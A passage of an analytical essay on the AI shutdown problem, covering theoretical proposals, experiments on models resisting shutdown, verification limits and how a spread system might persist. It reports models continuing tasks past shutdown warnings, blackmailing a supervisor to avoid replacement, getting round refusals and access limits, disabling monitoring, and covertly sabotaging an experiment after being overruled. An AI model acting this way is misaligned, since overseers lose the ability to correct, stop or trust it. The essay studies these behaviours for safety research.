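Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the purpose of the game was to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also describes an agent confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent slightly doubts that people would signal their real wishes, it may go ahead without asking.

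How much this matters depends on how the robot rates the worst case. In the example with 95% confidence, if the bad outcome is worth −180 instead of −20, the robot defers even to a person who is wrong 48% of the time. A robot that takes a possible disaster seriously will therefore accept correction from quite unreliable people. A robot is dangerous if it wrongly rates disaster as nearly impossible or not very bad, and nothing in the game prevents a designer from building such a robot by mistake.

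Neth argues that nobody has good grounds for thinking failures to defer would be extremely rare, and that a single failure could be irreversible. He does not show that they would be common. He also sees a dilemma in trying to prove that an AI system is safe. The strong assumptions that make a proof possible may not hold for real systems, and weaker assumptions, which cover more systems, prove little.

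### Thornley's theorems

Thornley approaches the problem from the other side and asks which agents will interfere with a shutdown button. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. His first theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options it has.
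- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what would follow each action and choosing accordingly.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
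- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Such an agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to get the button pressed if it prefers the other outcome.

These conditions are mostly modest. For example, an agent that failed the second could hardly carry out a plan. The theorem would not be a problem if an agent had no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents usually will have one. That theorem also assumes completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

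Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it discovers between zero and five facts. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that same long run. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given run and at most one run of the other length. This means that it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

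The first theorem also assumes that tampering uses up no resources. Thornley's third theorem suggests that an agent would often tamper even if it did. An agent with any patience will in some cases accept less success now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Patience is also part of what makes an agent useful for long projects.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant it picks up on a walk than drop it, but drops it when he asks. In Thornley's model, nobody tells the agent anything before it chooses. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. If the harm could be catastrophic, even a small rise in its probability might outweigh everything the agent could achieve by staying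 on. An agent that respects people's wishes would also distinguish between tampering with the button before a request and after one, so it would no longer meet the third condition.

This is a good reply for an agent that cares about harm to people and thinks they may know something it does not. But it relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, and Neth's objections apply to it too. A request also carries less information for an agent that already knows more than the person making it, and a superintelligence might often know more, or believe that it did.

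Thorstad's reply works best for the catastrophes he has in mind, where people can give an emphatic warning. But operators often want to stop a system on suspicion, before anyone can say what the harm would be, and such a request gives the agent weaker evidence.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley's own solution is to drop completeness. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a short argument for this. Suppose A1 and A2 are outcomes in which nobody presses the button, A2 is the better of the two, and B is an outcome in which someone presses it. People want the agent to work to get from A1 to A2, but not to use any resources to move between B and either of them. If the agent were indifferent between B and both A1 and A2, it would have to be indifferent between A1 and A2, and would have no reason to improve its work. So it must be unable to rank B against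 the other two.

A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that can remain even when one of them is made slightly better. A person choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and a slightly higher salary in law might not change that. Someone who was exactly indifferent would choose law for one extra dollar.

Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four between runs of the same length, but it would have no preference between the short and long run in any of the 36 pairs. It would then have no reason to give up facts to change how long it ran.

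The designers also want an agent to choose at random when it has no preference. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested this in 2026 in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In Thorstad's description, the agent collects coins before it shuts down and can postpone the shutdown by stepping on a particular square. Cullen and her colleagues trained agents with a reward function meant to make them vary the length of their runs while collecting as many coins as possible in each.

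They measured the agent's "neutrality" and "usefulness". Neutrality is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's choice of run length. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

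Thorstad's second criticism is that an agent can score well on this measure of usefulness while performing worse than an ordinary agent. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five and collect both coins on the board. An ordinary agent learns to do so. A neutral agent takes the longer run only half the time, yet it still gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects as many coins as it can in whichever run it takes. If the longer run offered 100 coins and the shorter run one, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent about 50 on average. Thorstad says that Cullen and her colleagues recognise that their measure differs from the everyday idea of usefulness.

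Part of this loss is intended, because designers don't want an agent that postpones its own shutdown to get more done. But an agent sometimes has to keep itself running to do its job well. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral delivery robot would have no preference between recharging and running down, and nobody would buy a robot that chose between them at random. To keep the loss small, designers would have to distinguish the shutdowns that people order from the ordinary ways a machine can stop working, and the agent would have to make the same distinction.

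### Making shutdown the goal

Soares and colleagues treated an agent that wants to shut down as a failure. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building one on purpose, with shutdown as its only final goal. They argue that developers might be able to train such an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and that the agent would avoid some dangers of instrumental convergence. It would also work as a tripwire, because a system that gained dangerous abilities would use them to switch itself off. They also argue that their proposal can overcome the worry that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down.

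Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes a design in which the system's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work. If the system can't reach its off switch, its best option is to do the work. Alternatively, shutdown could be its only goal, and the operators could promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. Conitzer compares the design to a safety valve that opens when the pressure reaches a certain level.

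His design places the system inside two sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it, and just outside it is a simple, reliable shutdown button. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. If they worry that the system might gain unrestricted internet access, for example, they can set up a website that shuts the system down as soon as it visits, and tell the system about it. A system that could already manipulate its operators should find it easier to get one of them to open the website than to threaten them.

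Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who use this design would never create a dangerous system. It assumes that below every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which four things hold:

1. Any system at or above the lower level can escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers finish testing some system between the two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
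4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong" and explains how each could fail. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability when they design the inner sandbox. Abilities might jump from harmless to dangerous between one system and the next. A company whose product kept switching itself off might strengthen the inner sandbox to get some work out of the product, and repeat this until the system was too dangerous to test.

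The third assumption depends on the system having exactly the goal its designers intended. If it cared only about ending its own operation, it might do so by destroying a great deal else, or might first create other AI systems to keep it off. Because training is imperfect, a model might also learn to complete every objective and delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, perhaps making large changes to the world in the process.

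Conitzer also discusses two practical problems. The system might waste its time on escape attempts, although he expects designers could make it soon give up and work. And if a system fails to reach its button for years, people may come to rely on it for essential services, and then it may one day succeed. He recommends escape routes that a system either finds at once or never finds. He presents the design as an extra safeguard alongside other methods and warns against false confidence in it.

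An advantage of this approach over the off-switch game is that the system does not need to understand what people want or trust their judgement. But its goal must be right in a different way, and developers cannot simply write a goal into a large model.

### From models to trained systems

The mathematical agents in these proposals have whatever preferences their designers write down, but developers of large models have to infer from a model's behaviour what it has learned in training. Perez, who reviewed about 130 sources on stopping AI systems, finds that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but that the work has "stopped short of a robust solution".

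The evidence for Thornley's proposal comes closest to showing that training can produce the intended behaviour, because the agents in the gridworlds learned it. But those agents had only a handful of moves and at most a few ways to affect their own shutdown. A large model with access to computers has far more, including some its developers have not thought of. Cullen and her colleagues have begun to extend their method to language models, but a model that varies the length of its runs in a test might still act differently when it has a long project to finish and a real chance to keep running.

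The theorems do not prove that a safe design is impossible. Thornley intends his conditions to guide the search for one, and his first theorem does not apply to an agent that violates any one of them. For a large trained model, however, no one has yet shown that training can instil the right preferences, that the model would keep them when it could gain by resisting shutdown, and that they would persist through further training and be shared by any new systems the model builds. Nor has anyone shown that a model with all these properties would be useful enough for companies to choose it over one without them.

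## What tests of current models show about shutdown

Since late 2024, researchers have tested how large models respond to shutdown. In one early test, Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a goal and led it to believe that pursuing this goal would get it shut down and that someone was monitoring its actions. Futurism reported that o1 tried to deactivate the monitoring in 5% of cases. Later experiments tested responses to shutdown more directly, but the most detailed results come from 2025 models that developers have since replaced.

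### A maths test with a shutdown in the middle

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. The models had to request each new problem, and partway through, a message warned them that the next request would trigger their shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

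Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He finds the effect of adding instructions more interesting. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when they told it to allow the shutdown even if that interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when they said that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

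Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, followed this up in 2025 with a similar test, mainly on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each condition 1,000 times and used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it requested the next problem straight after the warning. A model that tried to hand in its answers early counted as non-compliant, so their figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's.

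| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that complying takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

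In the last three conditions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 of their runs. If a model never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 0.3%. But a small change in wording can matter. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's own test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the instructions they had written themselves.

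Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the model had no advance instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. When it had been instructed to comply, there were fewer failures, and the share was 89%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the failures reflected confusion about which instruction took priority, and that the test offers little evidence of a drive to survive.

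Palisade's researchers agree that the behaviour comes largely from a tendency to finish the task, and say they never claimed it was a survival drive. But they do not accept that unclear instructions explain everything. In their tests, some models still resisted when told that shutdown took top priority. Resistance increased when the researchers moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions, even though developers usually train models to give standing instructions more weight. Using harder maths problems made almost no difference, although it should have made the exercise look less like a trick.

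They also point out that anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes a particular behaviour. Trying enough prompts can also turn up one that produces it, so it matters how long the researchers searched. Palisade's team found the resistance to shutdown on about their second attempt.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed models in fictional companies, with access to company email. In the best-known case, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Models from many developers sometimes behaved similarly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

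Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation, because the blackmail continued even when the researchers added explicit warnings to the prompt. An unfinished task does not fully explain it either. Most models still resorted to blackmail in a variation where they had no assigned goal and the emails stated that their replacement would have the same priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the replacement's priorities were the same. Lynch and his colleagues suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

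Anthropic later investigated whether the blackmail came from the text used in the model's initial training or from later training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. It now thinks the initial training was largely responsible, and that later training failed to suppress the behaviour because nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. If so, the model may partly have been imitating how people and fictional machines act when threatened. The blackmail would then be weaker evidence that the model had worked out for itself that survival is useful, but it would be no less harmful.

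Attempts to remove the behaviour bear on the design premise. Anthropic trained a model on good responses to scenarios very similar to the blackmail test and two related tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour across the three fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include reasoning about the model's values reduced the rate to 3%. Training on quite different examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data. Because these examples differed so much from the tests, their success suggests that the model learned something more general than how to pass them.

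Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test. However, according to a passage from Haiku 4.5's safety report quoted by the programmer and writer Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests. The company did not trust those results to show how the model would behave in a real situation. Training on artificial scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

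### Tests of newer models

The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the most capable current models, has no shutdown test. It does have tests of whether the model accepts other limits. In one, a second AI model has just refused to approve an action and told the model not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. In another, the model meets an obstacle such as an access error or a policy notice. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

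The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra on very difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. As in the maths test, clearer instructions removed most but not all of the behaviour.

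Apollo Research found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model either way.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for new failures in recent models from several developers. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and the project leader has overruled it. The model believes the experiment would remove another model's ability to report that it withdraws consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of those. Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. But all eleven blocked or changed the experiment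 without permission and told the team about it, in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs.

This scenario tests whether a model accepts correction, not whether it accepts its own shutdown. The model interfered because it objected to the experiment itself. Its survival was not at stake, and interfering did not help it finish its assigned work. Thorstad's objection to the motive premise is that an agent's other goals can make it more willing to accept shutdown. Here, a moral concern had the opposite effect and led models to override the people in charge.

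These rates should not be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they refined the scenario on only some of the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different version might have produced more interference from the others. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in the same way in other settings, including one in which an agent faced shutdown.

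### Survival, the task or confusion

These experiments suggest that a model may resist shutdown because it is trying to survive, trying to finish its task, or confused about what people want. Each explanation predicts different results, so further experiments could help distinguish them.

A model with a survival drive should prefer to stay on even when it has no work left. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all accepted shutdown after finishing their maths problems, which counts against a strong survival drive in those models. The clear instruction to shut down might have overridden a weak one. To test for a weak drive, researchers could let a model that has finished its work choose between shutting down and staying idle, without hinting at which they prefer. If it consistently chose to stay on, neither the task nor the instructions would easily explain the choice.

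A model whose only goal is to finish its task should accept shutdown if another system will do the remaining work equally well, and resist more when more of the work depends on it. Researchers could test this by keeping the shutdown instruction the same and varying whether another system takes over. The blackmail variation with an equivalent replacement came close to this, but some of the models did not accept what they read about the replacement. A better version would let the model check that its replacement could do the job.

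If a model resists shutdown because it is confused, it should stop resisting once it understands the instruction. Before the test, researchers could ask the model what it should do if a shutdown message appears halfway through the task. If it answers correctly and then resists anyway, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. The model might still think the message is part of a game, so researchers would also need a setting it believed was real.

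On present evidence, a tendency to finish the task, combined with ambiguity about which instruction takes priority, explains most of the results in the maths test. It explains Grok 4's results less well, because Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in two-thirds of runs when told to allow it even if this interfered with the task, an instruction that left little ambiguity. Blackmail by models that had not been assigned a goal is better evidence of something like self-preservation, although the fictional setting makes it difficult to interpret.

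A model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems behaves much like Russell's coffee robot, which has no survival drive either. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, even if a user gave the model its goal only a minute earlier. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results therefore weaken the claim that current models value their own existence, but they don't weaken this version of the motive premise.

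The test results matter more for the design premise. If developers could state a limit in plain words and rely on a model to obey it during any task, the shutdown problem would be much easier to solve. Most of the models tested obeyed a sufficiently clear instruction, but someone first has to foresee the situation and write that instruction. Training on longer projects might also strengthen a model's tendency to finish its work, so an instruction that works for ten maths problems might not work for a project that lasts months.

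### From the tests to a catastrophe

Thorstad examines an argument from results like these to existential risk. The argument is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so some future systems will probably do so too unless developers intervene substantially, and so some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He accepts that Palisade's study gives some support to the first two claims, but thinks it gives little to the last.

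One of his reasons is that nothing in the maths test caused significant harm, so even a model that cared about people had no special reason to stop. This applies less to the blackmail experiments, where the models chose to harm someone. Still, a system willing to blackmail one fictional supervisor might not be willing to end civilisation, so the experiments are poor evidence about that choice.

Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. He notes that most of the resistance that remained after the models were told to comply came from Grok 4, and that the DeepMind team eliminated resistance in the models it tested. These points are strong evidence against the claim that resistance is widespread or hard to remove in current models. They are less reassuring about careless developers, because a leading company released a model that frequently ignored an instruction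 to allow shutdown.

No experiment has tested a superintelligence, and greater ability could change the results in either direction. A more capable model should misunderstand its instructions less often, so resistance caused by confusion should become rarer. But it would also be better at judging whether resistance would succeed, and might comply only while it expected resistance to fail. The tests cannot easily distinguish such a model from one that would accept shutdown even if it could resist.

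Researchers also cannot stage a real catastrophe. They can tell a model in a simulation that many lives are at stake, but current models often suspect that such scenarios are tests, and more capable ones may recognise them more reliably. A model might comply in the simulation because it accepts the shutdown, or because it recognises that no lives are at stake.

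## Whether a dangerous system could be recognised before it runs

The foresight premise is that people could not reliably tell which AI systems are harmless before running them. If they could, a cautious developer could examine each new system and start only the harmless ones, even if nobody can design a superintelligence that reliably accepts shutdown. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the most ambitious argument for the premise, proving that no general procedure can decide whether a program will harm people. The Max Planck Society announced the result in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem is sound, but it proves much less than the press release's title claims.

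### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. For some programs, nobody knows which will happen. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, stopping only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, but mathematicians have not proved it. Running the program may not settle whether it ends, because a search that has gone on for a million steps could still end at the next one.

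The halting problem is the problem of working out whether a given program will stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly, in a finite time, for every program and input.

Suppose a program called H could always correctly determine whether any given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes a program's code and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If H's answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

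### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues start by supposing that there is a procedure, Harm, that correctly decides for any program and input whether running the program would harm people. They then argue as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then does something that harms people.
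3. T cannot harm anyone while it is isolated, and HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops.

Suppose a procedure, Harm, could always decide whether a program would harm people. Let HaltHarm be a program that runs another program, T, on an input, I, and harms people only if T finishes. A correct verdict on HaltHarm would then show whether T ever finishes. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. For instance, if T searched for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stopped on finding one, a correct verdict on HaltHarm would settle the conjecture.

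To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program a general-purpose computer can run, and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which they define as stopping the system whenever it would do harm and letting it act whenever it would not. The theorem does not rule out a sealed box that blocks everything the system does, including anything useful.

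The general form of the result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from it that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived, since no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

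Pérez-Acle shows that if a rule forbids a program from ever performing a certain action, running the program will eventually expose any violation, but no procedure can confirm every program that obeys the rule. That test is not much help to a developer who wants to know before the program runs. For a rule such as "answer every request eventually", no procedure can confirm every violation either.

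### What the theorem leaves open

A developer needs to know only whether the program it is about to run is dangerous, not whether every possible program is. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

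One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this objection. To show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs, they cited Turing machines (very simple abstract computers) with only five internal states. About 40 of these seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-checked proof that settles whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. The example still shows how quickly the work grows, since mathematicians had studied these machines for decades even though they are far simpler than any AI model.

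The programs that defeat a checker may also be rare. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, along with others built to defeat the checker, and describes the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about ordinary code, but less so about a superintelligence with a reason to look harmless. However, the superintelligence could copy Contrary's trick exactly only if it could run the checker on itself.

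Real computers also have limited memory and time, whereas Turing's proof assumes no limit on either. A developer who asks only whether a program will do harm within a year can always get an answer in principle. However, Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must do nearly as much computing as running the program for the whole period.

Another objection is that the theorem applies equally to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying about it. They reply that this confidence may not carry over to a superintelligence. The reply is reasonable, but it does not rely on the theorem. People trust phone apps because they have long experience with similar programs, because most apps can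 do little damage, and because someone can usually repair a fault. They might have none of these reasons to trust a first superintelligence.

### Refusing what nobody can prove safe

A checker can also leave some programs undecided. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs called deciders, which the same collaboration wrote before the five-state proof was complete. A decider outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". A safety checker could work in the same way, and a developer could refuse to run any program marked "unknown". One crude rule would be to refuse any program that contains the harmful action. This would rule out every version of HaltHarm, including the harmless ones in which T never stops.

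Alfonseca and colleagues say that any method for deciding whether a machine is harmful will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. But the developer can choose which errors to accept. If the checker approves only programs that it can prove safe, its only errors will be refusals of safe programs. Pérez-Acle likewise argues that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

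Programmers can reduce the number of refusals by writing software in a form that is easier to verify. CSER, for example, mentions a proof that an operating system correctly implements its specification, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention verified train scheduling. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers likewise build systems from components with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

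An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always halts. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check the output for all 2^L inputs. But a 40-character message takes 320 bits at eight bits per character, which gives about 10^96 possible inputs, far too many to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the same point with chess, whose roughly 10^44 positions are far too many for any computer to work through.

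An agent also runs its network repeatedly, using the results of one step to choose the next. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, explains that such a loop can remove the guarantee of halting even though each step finishes. A counter that ends the run after a set number of steps restores that guarantee, but the system may still do harm before it stops.

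### How far verification of neural networks has come

Large neural networks are not designed to be verified, and programmers cannot read their weights as they would read instructions. Researchers have developed tools that prove facts about smaller networks, and an annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams submitted tools. A typical task is to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the label a network gives it, or to find a change that does. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones, so a tool that cannot settle a case does better to return "unknown" than to guess.

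Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as "an open problem". The properties in the competition are also much easier to state than "this system will not harm people". A researcher can define a small change to an image with a few inequalities, but nobody has a comparable formula for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their proof by including a single operation that harms people by definition.

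Verification may be harder still for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that, for one simplified class of transformers, deciding whether two of them always behave identically is EXPSPACE-complete. Roughly, the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the networks. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that such hardness results describe the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

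No large model in use today has been proven harmless, so a ban on unproven systems would exclude them all. Alfonseca and colleagues expect this conflict between proving a system safe and making use of it to last. They argue that people would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that such work rules out the restrictions that verification needs. CSER replies that even an AI that surpassed people at every task they routinely face would not need to run arbitrary programs, and that developers could build it not to. The theorem would not apply to such an AI, but a network that never runs another program can still have far too many possible inputs to check. The restriction would also limit today's agents, which often write and run code.

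Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier can always be right, reach a verdict on every system, and run fast enough to use. A developer can work within this limit by accepting a verifier that reaches no verdict on some systems. He also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system that rewrites itself whether a safety property will survive the next change. From this he concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

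That conclusion does not follow, for the same reason that CSER gave in reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. Suppose a system counts as safe if its output never exceeds 100, and a fixed device outside its reach replaces any larger number with 100. Even if the system rewrites itself every night, it is easy to prove that no future version will break the rule.

Melo and colleagues propose a more general device of this kind, a filter that checks each output against a rule and replaces any output that fails with an acceptable one. This guarantees that every output satisfies the rule, however the network works, as long as the network always halts. But the guarantee is only as good as the rule, and Melo and colleagues say that writing the rule is the main difficulty in practice. A filter can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but not that medical advice will harm nobody. Filters are therefore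 better suited to enforcing a known boundary than to recognising a dangerous system.

### Testing instead of proof

Without a proof, which would cover every case within its assumptions, developers rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone tried. In the tests of shutdown behaviour, 1,000 runs revealed a lot, but establishing a very low failure rate takes many more. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure, all under conditions that resemble real use. Even at that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day could fail up to a thousand times daily.

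For most products, more testing under realistic conditions gradually reduces uncertainty. But a capable AI model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that, in that case, behavioural evidence alone cannot establish whether the model is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend.

This limit is separate from the halting problem and matters more for the foresight premise. CSER could answer the theorem by saying that developers need to judge only one particular system, but this limit prevents them from judging even that one. Tests can still reveal that a system is dangerous, as several of the shutdown experiments did, but a test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence that a system is safe.

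## Whether a system that has spread could be removed

If developers cannot show by proof or testing that a system is harmless, they may one day start a dangerous one. The means premise is that a superintelligence could then survive attempts to remove it. Cutting the power stops a system confined to a few known machines, so the premise mainly concerns a system that has copied itself to machines its operators do not control, as much simpler programs have done for decades.

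### Two worms

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. It reached an estimated 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers, though that usual figure was little better than a guess. Many of the infected machines slowed severely because the worm kept starting new copies of itself on them. Administrators disconnected their machines, while programmers at Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere analysed the worm and circulated fixes for the flaws it used. Most of the network was working again within days.

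Conficker, which began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, lasted far longer, although Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw a month earlier. The security company F-Secure estimated in January 2009 that nearly 9 million machines had the worm. Microsoft still detected it on 1.7 million in the last three months of 2011, and Hadi Asghari and colleagues counted nearly a million in 2015. These figures come from different methods, but they suggest that infections halved roughly every two years. Asghari and colleagues also found that national centres for helping owners clean their machines had made no visible difference.

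A coalition of companies and internet bodies contained the Conficker worm but did not eradicate it. The coalition took over the web addresses through which the worm was meant to receive instructions, and its makers abandoned it, which left it doing little harm. Eradication would have required action from millions of owners, many of whom never knew their computers were infected. Containment was easier because the worm could do nothing new without outside instructions, which a system that made its own plans would not need.

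### What a large model needs

Conficker took up well under a megabyte and ran on almost any Windows computer. A large AI model is much bulkier to copy and run. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, takes up about 1,050 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits (one byte). Storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits, reduces this to 525 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

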